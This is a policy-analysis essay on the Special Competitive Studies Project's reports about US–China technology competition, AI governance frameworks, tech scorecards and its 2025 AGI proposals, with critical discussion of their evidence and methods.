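Private groups often continue to press for a commission's proposals after it closes. After the 9/11 Commission closed in 2004, its members formed the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, which graded the government's progress and shut down at the end of 2005. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same law as the AI commission, closed in December 2021. Its successor, CSC 2.0, began work the next year at the think tank FDD. Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, led it, and the former co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, stayed on.

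It was therefore normal for Bajraktari and Schmidt to continue together under a new name. The two successor bodies also worked together. According to FDD, Bajraktari and Montgomery moderated the 2023 event at which Schmidt and Gallagher discussed their commissions.

The project differed from CSC 2.0 in its funding and control. Schmidt chaired the AI commission, then chaired its successor and paid for it through his own foundation. CSC 2.0 has a small staff and is housed at an existing think tank, FDD. FDD has private donors and firm views on foreign policy, but neither of CSC 2.0's co-chairs owned it. Both were serving members of Congress when CSC 2.0 began, so they answered to voters and were subject to congressional ethics rules.

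The project also moved further from its original task than CSC 2.0 did. CSC 2.0 has published studies of new subjects, such as the security of water systems and aviation, but it also reports each year on how far the government has carried out the Solarium commission's recommendations. Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that "getting AI right was only the beginning" and extended their work to other technologies. This may help explain why no one has tracked the AI commission's recommendations as carefully.

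### The contest to 2030

The project published *Mid-Decade Challenges* on 12 September 2022. Schmidt and Bajraktari described it as a statement of the "why and what" of a national strategy, with detailed action plans to follow over the next year. It sets out six challenges, which match the six panels:

- choosing and developing important technologies;
- rebuilding the country's industrial base;
- governing AI;
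- competing for influence abroad;
- preparing the armed forces for new kinds of war;
- improving intelligence.

The commission had called China an AI peer in many areas. In its release for the report, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) quoted Schadlow calling China America's "most capable technology peer", a judgment about technology in general.

The project argued that the United States had nearly lost three "battlegrounds": microelectronics, 5G networks and AI. American companies had let chip manufacturing move to East Asia because that made commercial sense. Chinese companies had been on course to supply network equipment to much of the world until American diplomacy and export controls slowed them. The United States had produced a national AI plan four years after China. In each case, the project wrote, the government had acted late because no official was responsible for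 noticing which technologies would matter.

The project thought that the years from 2025 to 2030 would be critical. In its view, China's leaders had to achieve their main goals in this decade, because an ageing population and slower growth would weaken the country afterwards unless new technology offset these problems. As that decline approached, they might take greater risks, including over Taiwan. In the same years, companies and governments would be choosing which AI, biotechnology and energy systems to build on. In Washington, a new presidential term would begin in 2025, and Congress had only one full legislative cycle left before then.

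The claim about China's decline relied on a study that the project had commissioned from Fathom, an economic consultancy. The rest is a reasonable argument for acting soon, but the project went further and wrote that the world would know by the end of the decade which political system had prevailed. The same report also called for institutions that could last through a "multi-decade competition". If the competition will last that long, missing the 2030 deadline would be less serious than the opening pages suggest.

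### The technologies the project chose

In 2022 the project judged that China led in 5G, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries. It gave the United States a small lead in AI and modest leads in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space technology and cloud computing, all of which it thought China could overturn. It called these its "initial assessments" and acknowledged that others disagreed. It did not explain how it had measured a lead, which matters because a country can be ahead in research and behind in manufacturing. A year later Bajraktari told the Senate forum that the United States led the world in AI and was home to almost all the leading generative models.

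The project named six fields that it expected to matter most up to 2030. Three were already contested: AI, new kinds of computing and new networks. The others were biotechnology, energy generation and storage, and new methods of manufacturing. The project expected advances in one field to speed up progress in the rest, as when AI helps chemists find drugs or physicists control a fusion reaction. Critics later objected that Schmidt had investments in some of the fields the report favoured.

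The project proposed three groups of questions for choosing among technologies. The first is about the technology itself, such as whether it could change the military balance or speed up many other industries, as electricity did. The second is about rivals, including whether they are ahead or likely to get ahead. The third covers what the United States needs to do, and whether the market would put the country in a strong position without government help.

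The questions are sensible, and the last group guards against paying companies for what they would do anyway. But the project did not weight the questions, and it told policymakers not to expect a threshold that would decide the choice for them. Two careful teams could give the same answers to every question and still choose different technologies. The method therefore helps people discuss a choice but does not show that the choice is right. The six fields are a considered opinion, listed in no order of importance.

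### The price of losing

The project said "trillions of dollars" were at stake, a figure from a scenario in the report's introduction. In that scenario, China controls most of the world's digital networks and captures most of the value of the next wave of technologies. Countries that depend on Chinese systems, including American allies, move closer to Beijing. China annexes Taiwan. It also cuts off supplies of advanced chips and rare earth minerals, which causes a depression in the United States.

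The introduction gives no calculation behind the trillions. An estimate would need the size of the future markets, the share that American companies would lose, a period of years and some idea of how likely the scenario is. The scenario treats all of China's gains as American losses, although Americans who bought cheaper Chinese batteries, for example, would get part of the benefit. The evidence is better for particular weaknesses. The project cited an industry study which found that Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced chips. That dependence would be dangerous even if nothing else in the scenario came true.

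Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari discussed the report with journalists on the day it came out. The transcript is the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022). Schmidt joined by phone from an aircraft after 36 hours in Ukraine. He worried that Americans thought they had finished the job when the CHIPS Act became law a month earlier.

A reporter asked what winning would look like. Schmidt talked about "platform wars" and gave two examples of Chinese success, the network equipment maker Huawei and the video app TikTok. Bajraktari wanted the country never to be "5G'd again", which he called the report's bumper sticker. Like the report, Work first described what losing would look like, adding that American companies would lose trillions of dollars in future revenue. He then said he wanted the United States to control the world's digital infrastructure and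 dominate technology platforms.

Work's answer is nearly what he feared from China, with the United States in China's place. It leaves out the possibility that neither country dominates, which many other governments might prefer. The report acknowledged that most countries did not want to choose between the two powers. It advised Washington to show them that trusted technology served their own interests, which is harder to do if the American aim is control.

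### Weapons and the control of AI

The journalists also asked about autonomous weapons, and Work defended the commission's 2021 position. He described a commander who decides to destroy a group of 50 enemy tanks 150 miles away. A missile releases 100 guided munitions over the group, and each munition selects its own target within seconds. Work considered this lawful because a person had chosen to destroy those tanks, and the order in which the munitions hit them did not matter.

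Schmidt agreed with him but pointed to cases that the principle does not settle. A person might authorise an attack on a city, and the computer might then carry it out in a horrific way. Engineers could build a rifle that fired only at people of another race. Human approval at the start would not make either acceptable. He worried more about speed, because AI systems would have to make some decisions faster than any person could. Work replied that the armed forces had already accepted this for defence against cyberattacks and large missile raids. For other uses, he proposed that the military should not use an autonomous system if it causes more unintended harm than a person would. This test depends on trials that resemble real combat, which the commission had said did not yet exist for AI.

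When another journalist asked whether people could lose control of AI, Schmidt said that this was not what they should worry about. No system could yet choose its own goals, he said, although many people expected that to change within a couple of decades. He was more concerned about people using AI to design viruses, followed by cyberattacks and misinformation.

### A White House body for technology

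In 2021 the commission had asked for a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president and had drafted the order to create it. The project was less definite in 2022. It wanted a body that could coordinate the government's work with that of companies, analyse technologies and rivals, and put plans into action, but it thought that several institutions might share these tasks. It described three ways to create one:

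- The president could act by executive order, as President Clinton did when he set up the National Economic Council in 1993. This is quick, but the next president can undo it.
- Congress could pass a law, as it did for the National Security Council in 1947. Bills for a competitiveness council and for an Office of Global Competition Analysis were already before Congress.
- If the government did nothing, a partnership between public and private bodies could provide analysis and bring people together, although it could not carry out policy.

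The project thought the council and the analysis office would make a "powerful duo". The office would study long-term trends at some distance from daily politics, and the council would act on its findings from inside the White House. By the 2023 Senate forum, Bajraktari had dropped the alternatives and was asking for both, with the office telling the council which technologies mattered for security.

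The third option closely resembles the project itself, a private organisation that does analysis and brings officials together with companies. The project wrote that it had already "prototyped" the evaluation process it was recommending, through its own meetings over the previous year, which gave it some practical knowledge of how such a body might work. But without a public body, groups like the project would decide which technologies deserved national support, though Congress had not chosen their members and the public could not attend their meetings.

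## 2023 to 2026: reports on technology competition with China and on AI rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the project published its first major report. That report treated AI as one of six important fields and covered its regulation only in outline. The project then began to study generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code on request, and which uses of AI the government should regulate. It also kept comparing American technology with China's, changing its method over time.

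### The generative AI report

SCSP published *Generative AI* on 12 September 2023, a year to the day after the first report. Andrew Moore, the former commissioner from Google's cloud business, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell led the task force behind it, and some of the largest developers of AI models took part. The developers knew the technology better than anyone in government, but they also stood to gain if officials took the project's advice and used more of it. While writing, the project's staff used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to summarise research and look for counterarguments, and said that people had closely reviewed the results.

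The project wanted the United States and its allies to lead in AI and write the rules for it, while avoiding "a destabilizing AI arms race". It compared the period with the years before the First World War, when industrial growth, clashing ideologies and an uncertain balance of power led to disaster. To prevent a repeat, it called for talks between governments, shared rules and "enforceable consequences addressing AI weapons". Enforcement would face the difficulty of verifying compliance, which the commission had raised as an objection to a ban on autonomous weapons.

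The second half of the report consists of six memos to senior officials. The project proposed that the president and Congress create new technology institutions and launch a set of "moonshots", its term for large government efforts, each with one ambitious goal. It advised the State Department to promote American and allied technology abroad, and to lead the design of international bodies that would reduce the gravest risks. The Pentagon had set up a group on generative AI, Task Force Lima, a month earlier. The project wanted the department to create a unit for experiments with AI models, train models on military material and build an "Automated Orchestration Platform". This system, which developers would now call an AI agent, would take a request, split it into tasks, find the right data and tools, and finish the work with little or no supervision.

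The project was less careful with some of its evidence for urgency. It noted that ChatGPT had 100 million users within six months, while personal computers took nearly a decade to reach that number. The difference is partly due to price, because a computer in the 1980s cost thousands of dollars and ChatGPT was a free website that people could open on devices they already owned.

SCSP judged that the models Chinese companies had shown in public were "at least a few months behind" the best American ones, and it listed several obstacles to catching up. Less than 2% of text on the web was in Chinese, against nearly 60% in English, and companies were wary of releasing models that might produce text the censors would object to. China also depended on American-designed chips for training, with Nvidia holding as much as 95% of the Chinese market for the main type. The project warned that Chinese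 companies might get round these obstacles with rented cloud computing and open-source models, and it proved correct about open-source models.

### War games and action plans

The project thought that the war in Ukraine, where drones use AI to find and track targets, showed a wider change in how armies fight. In 2023 it ran a series of war games with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, to explore how new technology, especially commercial products, might help defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion. In an article about the games that August in the trade publication Breaking Defense, Ylber Bajraktari of the project and Jim Mitre of RAND argued that such technology could help defeat a Chinese missile barrage. War games are useful for learning how commanders might use a new tool and where a plan fails, but they are weaker evidence that the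 tool would work, because the organisers usually decide in advance how well it performs.

The 2022 report had promised detailed action plans, and the project published separate plans for computing, networks, energy and, in 2024, advanced manufacturing. In manufacturing, the project hoped that new techniques and software that controls whole production lines could offset China's advantage in size if enough American factories adopted them.

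Many of the obstacles the project found in these fields arose within the United States. Congress let the Federal Communications Commission's power to auction radio spectrum lapse in March 2023 and restored it only in July 2025. A programme to replace Chinese equipment in American networks was underfunded for years until Congress added $3 billion in December 2024. The project also had hopes for Open RAN, a set of standards that lets phone companies mix equipment from different suppliers, but acknowledged that the technology was immature. It worried that data centres might use up to 8% of American electricity by 2030 while new power sources waited for permits. These delays would be worth fixing even if China were not a rival. Competition gives politicians a reason to act on them, but it may also lead politicians to favour the problems that look most like a contest.

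### Who should regulate AI

In June 2023 the project published a memo on options for an AI governance authority. Bajraktari presented the project's preferred option at the Senate forum that autumn. In the near term, existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, so the agency that approves medical devices would also judge medical AI. In the longer term, a central authority could handle issues that cut across sectors and fill any gaps.

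Regulators who know a sector can judge a use of AI in context, and they already have legal powers. Relying on them works less well for general-purpose models. People use the same chatbot for medical questions, legal drafting and programming, so a fault in the underlying model may concern several regulators without being the main responsibility of any. The project recognized this problem, but its solution was a central authority, which it had postponed.

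In November 2023, SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*. It offers regulators a way to choose which uses of AI to examine, because even a single sector has too many for officials to examine them all. The two organisations wanted an alternative to the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorted uses of AI into categories of risk. According to Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023), they thought those categories were too rigid and took no account of benefits. Rama Elluru, a senior director at SCSP, told Axios that missing out on the benefits of AI "is actually a big harm in itself".

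### The framework applied to one example

Suppose a hospital group wants software that reads breast scans and clears the ones it considers normal without a doctor looking at them. The regulator first does a quick check of whether this use could foreseeably affect health, safety or basic rights, or bring a large benefit. If not, the regulator records the reason and stops. This software plainly could affect health, because it could miss a tumour.

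Next, the regulator lists possible harms and benefits under ten pairs of headings. The harms are physical injury, psychological injury, lost opportunities, lost money, lost liberty, lost privacy, environmental damage, manipulation, damage to society and democracy, and worse performance at work. For example, misdiagnosis belongs under physical injury, and earlier detection of disease belongs under the matching benefit, physical health.

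The regulator then gives each harm eight scores from 1 to 5. Four measure severity: how badly the harm affects people, how many it reaches, whether it falls unfairly on some groups, and how long it lasts. The other four measure likelihood: how probable the harm is, how often it would happen, how hard it is to detect in time, and how little choice people have about being exposed to it. The regulator adds up each set of four, divides it by the maximum of 20, and multiplies the two results:

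harm magnitude = (severity total ÷ 20) × (likelihood total ÷ 20)

A missed tumour might score 5, 3, 3 and 5 for severity, a total of 16. For likelihood, it might score 2 for probability, 2 for frequency, 4 for difficulty of detection (because no doctor sees the cleared scans) and 4 for lack of choice, a total of 12. Benefits also have four scores for size, but only two for likelihood (probability and frequency). Earlier detection might score 15 out of 20 for size and 7 out of 10 for likelihood. These illustrative scores give the following results.

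| | Severity or size | Likelihood | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tumour, no doctor checks | 16/20 | 12/20 | 0.48 |
| Missed tumour, a doctor checks every scan | 16/20 | 8/20 | 0.32 |
| Earlier detection | 15/20 | 7/10 | 0.525 |

The middle row assumes that a doctor's check lowers the scores for detection and choice from 4 to 2. This reduces the harm by a third even though the software is no better, so the method directs attention to how people use a system.

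The regulator decides whether the use is of high consequence by comparing the results with a threshold or with each other. The framework suggests several tests, such as whether any category of harm exceeds a certain level or whether total harms exceed total benefits, but leaves the levels blank. The unchecked software's harms alone would be enough to flag it at a threshold of 0.4, but not at 0.5. Even at 0.5, the regulator might flag it for its benefits, since the framework also covers good consequences. Flagging the software means only that it deserves attention, and the regulator must still choose a response, such as a ban, safety conditions or a subsidy.

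The last stage is to check the software again later, since new scanners or different patients could make it less accurate. The framework leaves open whether the regulator or the company should do this. It also recommends a public register of the uses that regulators have assessed, with exceptions for national security and justified trade secrets.

SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory warned that the scores are only a ranking, so a 4 is not exactly twice a 2, but their formula adds and multiplies the scores as if they were exact. Averaging the harms in a category, one of the suggested ways to score it, causes a worse problem. If the regulator adds a minor second harm with a magnitude of 0.08 to the missed tumour, the score for physical injury falls from 0.48 to 0.28, so the more thorough list makes the software look safer. The framework also allows a weighted sum, which avoids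 this problem, and a regulator would do better to start with that method.

The framework's flexibility also makes it less predictable for companies, although the project wanted rules that gave them certainty. A company can look up a fixed list of risky uses before it builds anything, but under the framework it would have to guess the regulator's scores, weights and thresholds. A register of past decisions would help, but only after regulators had made enough of them.

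### How the project decides who is ahead

The project has compared the United States and China three times. SCSP's *Platforms Panel Interim Panel Report* (2023) assessed twelve technologies as they stood in 2022. SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (January 2025) updated that assessment for the incoming Trump administration. The project also intended the update as an example of what the White House technology council that the commission had proposed could produce if a president ever created it. For the third comparison, in 2026, the project introduced a new method, the Tech Scorecard.

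For the 2025 edition, the project's staff decided whether the United States or China led in each of twelve technologies, or whether the technology was "contested", meaning it had no clear leader. They also judged which way the competition was moving and how confident they were. They preferred evidence of technology in actual use and treated research papers as an indirect sign. The indicators varied by technology, and the staff used judgment rather than a formula to reach each verdict. The table lists seven of the twelve, with the project's confidence in brackets.

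| Technology | Verdict in 2025 | Direction | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Contested (moderate) | Contested (moderate) | US private investment almost nine times China's in 2023 |
| Biopharmaceuticals | Contested (moderate) | Contested (moderate) | US share of biotechnology patents 39%, China's 10% |
| Fusion energy | US lead (high) | Towards contested (low) | US companies raised over $6 billion of $8 billion worldwide |
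| Advanced batteries | China lead (high) | Towards contested (low) | Chinese capacity 1,705 gigawatt-hours, American 93 |
| Advanced manufacturing | China lead (high) | Towards China (medium) | China makes nearly 35% of world output, the US about 12% |
| Commercial drones | China lead (high) | Towards China (high) | One Chinese company, DJI, has over 90% of the consumer market |
| 5G networks | China lead (high) | Towards China (high) | Over 4 million Chinese base stations, about 100,000 American |

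SCSP's verdicts on which country leads are mostly more reliable than the numbers behind them. For 5G, SCSP put the American total at about 100,000 base stations, but also gave a figure of 77 for every 100,000 residents. The United States has roughly 335 million people, so the total implies about 30 per 100,000, and the two figures cannot both be right. China leads on either measure, but the totals suggest it has 40 times as many stations, while the per-resident figures suggest it has less than three times as many per resident. The difference for users is smaller still, with average download speeds of 139 megabits a second in China and 123 in the United States.

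In fusion, the United States led China on some measures and trailed on others. An American laboratory was the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers put in, and 25 of the world's 45 fusion companies were American. But the Chinese government was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the American budget, and China was producing ten times as many fusion PhDs. China also controls many of the rare earths and much of the manufacturing that commercial reactors would need. The project therefore feared that the United States would invent fusion power and China would build it, as happened with solar panels. It has since published a separate report on the fusion supply chain. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)* also lists reports on electric vehicles and on China's challenge to American leadership in space, where the project judged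 in 2022 that the United States had a modest lead.

The most important change between 2022 and 2025 was in AI, where the rating went from a small American lead to contested. The 2025 edition is inconsistent on this, since its summary still lists AI among the fields where the United States "maintains leadership". Biotechnology went from a modest American lead to contested, though the 2025 rating covers only biopharmaceuticals. China's four leads in 2025 included advanced manufacturing but no longer hypersonic weapons.

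### The 2026 scorecards

SCSP's *Project Overview* said officials needed a better guide because the available measures conflict. For example, Chinese researchers may publish more of the influential work on generative AI, while American companies have most of the market. The project also noted that the intelligence agencies assess only China's side and have no mandate to compare it with America's.

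The new method divides each technology into five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, the market, talent, and "national leverage", meaning how well the government uses its power to help the industry. Indicators for innovation include patents, academic papers and how well the systems perform. In robotics, the number of robots a country makes counts heavily toward industrial capacity. Analysts score each country from 1 (negligible) to 5 (dominant) on each indicator, and rate each indicator's importance as high, medium or low. The country with the higher weighted average leads the category. The project gives no overall score because that would require deciding how much each category matters. Instead, experts judge who is ahead based on the five results.

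SCSP acknowledged that the method relies on expert judgment and that Chinese data may be missing or wrong. The choice of weights can also decide which country leads in a category. Suppose the United States scores 5 and 2 on two indicators and China scores 3 and 4. With equal weights, they tie at 3.5. The United States leads by 4.25 to 3.25 if the first indicator counts three times as much as the second, and China leads by 3.75 to 2.75 if the weights are reversed.

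"National leverage" is the most doubtful category. A government strategy that works should already show up as more factories, better research or more skilled workers, so scoring the strategy as well counts the same success twice, and a strategy that doesn't work is not much of an advantage. The category also suits the project's own advice, because the project has asked for a coordinated national technology strategy since 2022 and now marks the United States down in its scorecards for lacking one.

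By late November 2026 the project had published five scorecards. SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) puts China ahead in robotics and the United States slightly ahead in quantum technology. In self-driving vehicles and small nuclear reactors, the project found the United States ahead in innovation but thought China was better at building and deploying the results. In biotechnology, it gave the United States the lead in innovation, commercialisation and talent, but warned that this could change by 2030.

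The biotechnology verdict reverses that of 2025, when the project wrote that China excelled at commercialising medicines and synthetic biology while the United States led in innovation. American companies may have improved, but the new method is a likelier explanation. The 2025 edition counted China's production capacity as part of its commercial strength, whereas the scorecard puts production in a separate category. The project notes on its website that the two methods are distinct, so the changed verdict alone doesn't show that either country has advanced relative to the other.

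Robotics is easier to check. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots that factories installed worldwide in 2024, up from 51.1% the year before, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. That share supports the verdict on production and use, but it is weaker evidence of how well Chinese factories use their robots. The project's 2025 edition cited a 2022 Chinese survey in which only 4% of manufacturers had reached the most advanced level of automation.

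### The AI verdict in late 2026

None of the five scorecards covers AI, the subject the project built its reputation on. The project's latest assessment of AI in this series is therefore from January 2025, when it called the field contested.

At first, events supported it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that same month, and in February R1 briefly matched the best American model. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's yearly AI Index, reported that by March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The Next Web described the gap as less than three percentage points, but Arena scores are ratings, like those of chess players, and the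 ratio between them means little.

The position in late 2026 is less even. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and freely adapt, are Chinese and some months behind. "Contested" fairly describes the field as a whole, but the United States leads in the most capable models.

The project estimated in 2023 that Chinese models were at least a few months behind American ones, and that estimate would also fit 2026. This seems to contradict the test scores, where the gap has shrunk since May 2023, when it was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks. One likely explanation is that scores bunch together as models near the top of a test, even if the country behind still reaches each level months later. The headline of Rogelberg (2026), *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, therefore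 describes the gap in scores better than the delay. The article reported the AI Index's finding on performance, along with China's lead in patents and publications.

Private investment turned out to be a poor guide to AI performance. The project's main figure for American strength in 2025 was that US private investment was almost nine times China's. In the 2026 AI Index it was 23 times China's, yet the gap in performance had narrowed. The figure leaves out Chinese state money and includes spending on data centres that may take years to produce better models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warned that the measures of AI competition are "constantly shifting" and that assumptions are overturned every few months. A scorecard that the project updates once a year or less will often be out of date.

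The project's view of chips is harder to test. In 2023 it named rented cloud computing as a way around China's dependence on American chip designs, and the US government was already looking at how to restrict that access. By 2025 SCSP had noticed that Chinese developers were also using open-source models to get more out of the hardware they had. Closing off the cloud would probably widen the gap of some months if computing power still limits these developers, but it would matter much less if efficiency can make up for scarce chips.

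### Is it a race?

Everything the project publishes on these subjects assumes that the United States and China are competing for leadership and that leadership matters a great deal. Critics reply that a race can make AI more dangerous for both sides. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of this argument, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner took less care. In this model the danger can grow when teams are more hostile to one another, because losing to a rival then seems almost as bad as a disaster. It also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities.

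Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carries its own risks. If American officials say they must win, Chinese officials have more reason to hurry, which then seems to prove the Americans right. By this argument, the project's reports may help create the contest they describe. The scorecards might also do harm by showing each side how close the other is.

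The model assumes a single finishing line and one winner, but American and Chinese companies have passed each other several times without either gaining lasting control. It also treats each country as one team, though American companies would still be racing against each other if China dropped out. Still, it captures a real problem for the project, which wants the United States both to stay ahead and to avoid an arms race. A country with a large lead can slow down for safety tests without losing it, but a country in a "contested" field may feel that it cannot. The project's own judgment that the field is contested therefore makes its two aims harder to combine.

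Another criticism is that the two countries may have different goals. In written testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and a race to artificial general intelligence. But China has put much of its effort into using AI in factories, vehicles and public services. An American policy aimed only at building the most powerful model could succeed and still leave China ahead in much of the economy. The project has partly accepted this criticism, since its scorecards measure production and use as well as invention.

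The project answers the charge that it is encouraging a race by saying that the competition already exists. Bajraktari called strategic competition with China "the defining feature of world politics today" in SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Fall Report* (2023). David Lin, who directs the project's work on future technologies, pointed in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025) to the Chinese government's published aim of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. He also named two Beijing institutes that openly seek artificial general intelligence. If China would press on regardless, the United States would lose its influence over the rules by holding back, and its restraint might make nobody safer.

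That is a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone, but a weaker one to those who want both countries to slow down together, because a government's published goals don't show what it would accept in a negotiation. Lin's own account of DeepSeek also complicates the picture of a race between states. He described a small, moderately funded group of engineers with no direct government connection, so the Chinese model that most alarmed Washington did not come from Beijing's plan. The project supports talks with China and international rules for the gravest risks, but its reports give far more detail on how to stay ahead than on what the United States might offer in such talks or how either side could verify the other's compliance.

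## 2024 to 2026: proposals on artificial general intelligence

In 2021 the commission mentioned "more general AI" only as one of many research subjects that deserved public money. By late 2024 the project was treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the main prize in the competition with China. On 30 September 2024, five weeks before the presidential election, Bajraktari published "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming" in Foreign Policy. He expected the next president to have to deal with the arrival of AGI.

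In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a permanent body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top recommendation of its yearly report. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and geopolitics, called the evidence for this recommendation "threadbare". The Special Competitive Studies Project made a similar proposal in January 2025.

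### The memo of January 2025

SCSP set out its advice in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo in a series for the new administration. The web version has the same text under the title *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. The stated objective was to "ensure U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency", which presumably means American dominance in AGI during the coming presidential term.

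The project did not define AGI in the memo. It referred instead to a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed, which ranks AI systems by how well they perform across a wide range of tasks:

- emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better;
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult;
- expert: as good as the top 10% of skilled adults;
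- virtuoso: as good as the top 1%;
- superhuman: better than everyone.

Morris and her colleagues placed the first version of ChatGPT at the "emerging" level. On their scale, a weak form of AGI already existed when the project wrote its memo, so there was no single moment at which one country could win. The project expected "the next level", presumably "competent", in 2025.

It gave little support for that forecast. A footnote cites a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bajraktari's own article. Altman had written that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, which is a looser claim than saying AI will reach a particular level on a scale, and his company sells such agents. The general sense of urgency has held up better. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly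 all intellectual work, as early as 2027.

### Three levels of comparison with China

The project compared the United States and China on the current state of their AI, national ambition and infrastructure. It concluded that American companies had the best-performing models "for now", but that China was better organised to pursue AGI. The table gives the main evidence.

| Level | Measure | United States | China |
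|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Private investment, 2023 | Almost nine times China's | – |
| Current AI | Leading models | OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama | DeepSeek V3, reportedly better than both |
| Ambition | Named national AGI programmes | None | Two institutes in Beijing |
| Infrastructure | Electricity generated, 2022 | 4,439 terawatt-hours | 8,950 terawatt-hours |
| Infrastructure | Share of the world's largest data centres | Half | No figure |
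| Infrastructure | Share of the cloud computing market, 2023 | Over 60% | No figure |
| Infrastructure | Share of world chip sales | Nearly half | No figure |
| Infrastructure | 5G base stations, mid-2023 | No figure | Over 3 million |
| Infrastructure | State support for chips since the mid-2010s | At most half of China's | Well over $100 billion |

The electricity figures are the most striking, and they point to a real problem, because data centres need a great deal of power. But total generation mostly reflects the size of a country's population and industry. In 2022 the United States generated about 13,300 kilowatt-hours per person and China about 6,300, so the same data would put the United States ahead by two to one. A president would need to know how much power is free for new data centres and how quickly a developer can get a grid connection, and neither country's total shows this.

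For its figure on chip subsidies, the project cited an industry study from 2020, two years before the CHIPS and Science Act provided about $50 billion for factories and research. China's $100 billion is still about double that, so the comparison may be right, but only if one ignores the act's tax credit. 5G base stations carry AI services to users and have little to do with training a model.

The project also counted patents and publications, and warned that the American totals might fall as large companies became more secretive. A fall for that reason would be little evidence of what the companies could do.

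Ambition is the most disputed part of the comparison. The project relied on the two Beijing institutes and the 2030 target that Lin also cited in testimony. That target comes from a 2017 plan for AI as a whole. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the supposed race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative", because Beijing's strategy prioritizes long-term development while American companies pursue superintelligence.

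Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that Beijing is combining the pursuit of AGI with the wide use of AI rather than choosing between them. Part of its evidence is a remark by the head of Alibaba that AGI is certain, but this is clearer evidence of what a company wants investors to believe than of state policy. Official language is better evidence, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes a Chinese planning text that encourages work on several kinds of AI and the exploration of "pathways toward" AGI. The passage shows that AGI is a goal of the Chinese state, but it is one goal among many, and the text calls for exploring ways to reach it, which is a weaker commitment than racing to do so.

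### Moonshots, a cluster and a committee

The project wanted the government to run several "moonshot" programmes at once, in place of what it called the Biden administration's "pilot programs". The programmes would acquire "AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes". One of the project's senior advisers explained the memo in an SCSP podcast, *AGI with PJ Maykish*. The podcast cited the Apollo programme, the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed (the government's effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines) as models.

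One programme would be a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a large computing cluster on a military base in the region. The project expected that a base would give officials close access to AGI applications and let builders avoid slow civilian permits and use military engineers. The president's AI adviser would oversee the work and a general would lead it. The project compared this to Warp Speed, but in Warp Speed the general ran operations while a civilian scientist, Moncef Slaoui, led the choice of vaccines. Using a base would also not add to the power supply. Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, already has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and large new ones have waited years for a grid connection.

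The White House would also set up a six-month steering committee modelled on the National Defense Research Committee. President Roosevelt created that committee in 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, and put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge. Its scientists could give research contracts to universities and companies. The committee drove early work on radar and took over the government's small uranium programme. This precedent supports the project's view that a few well-placed experts can start quickly if they have money to spend. It also shows the limits of a committee, because within a year Roosevelt had put it under a larger agency that Congress could fund directly.

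A modern version made up of outside technologists would probably have to follow FACA's rules on open meetings, as the AI commission did. The project did not discuss this, or how to handle members who owned shares in AI companies.

For the longer term, the project proposed a small team of strategists in the vice president's office to follow competition in energy, networks, data centres and computing. The team would be a much reduced version of the commission's Technology Competitiveness Council.

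### Could the government afford several?

The project argued in a single sentence that the country could afford more than one moonshot because AGI, unlike the space race, "is not a pure hardware game". It gave no cost estimate, whereas the commission had given one for most of its proposals.

The premise is sound, because better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with fewer chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 cost less than $6 million in chip time. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and hardware purchases, but it still shows how much software matters.

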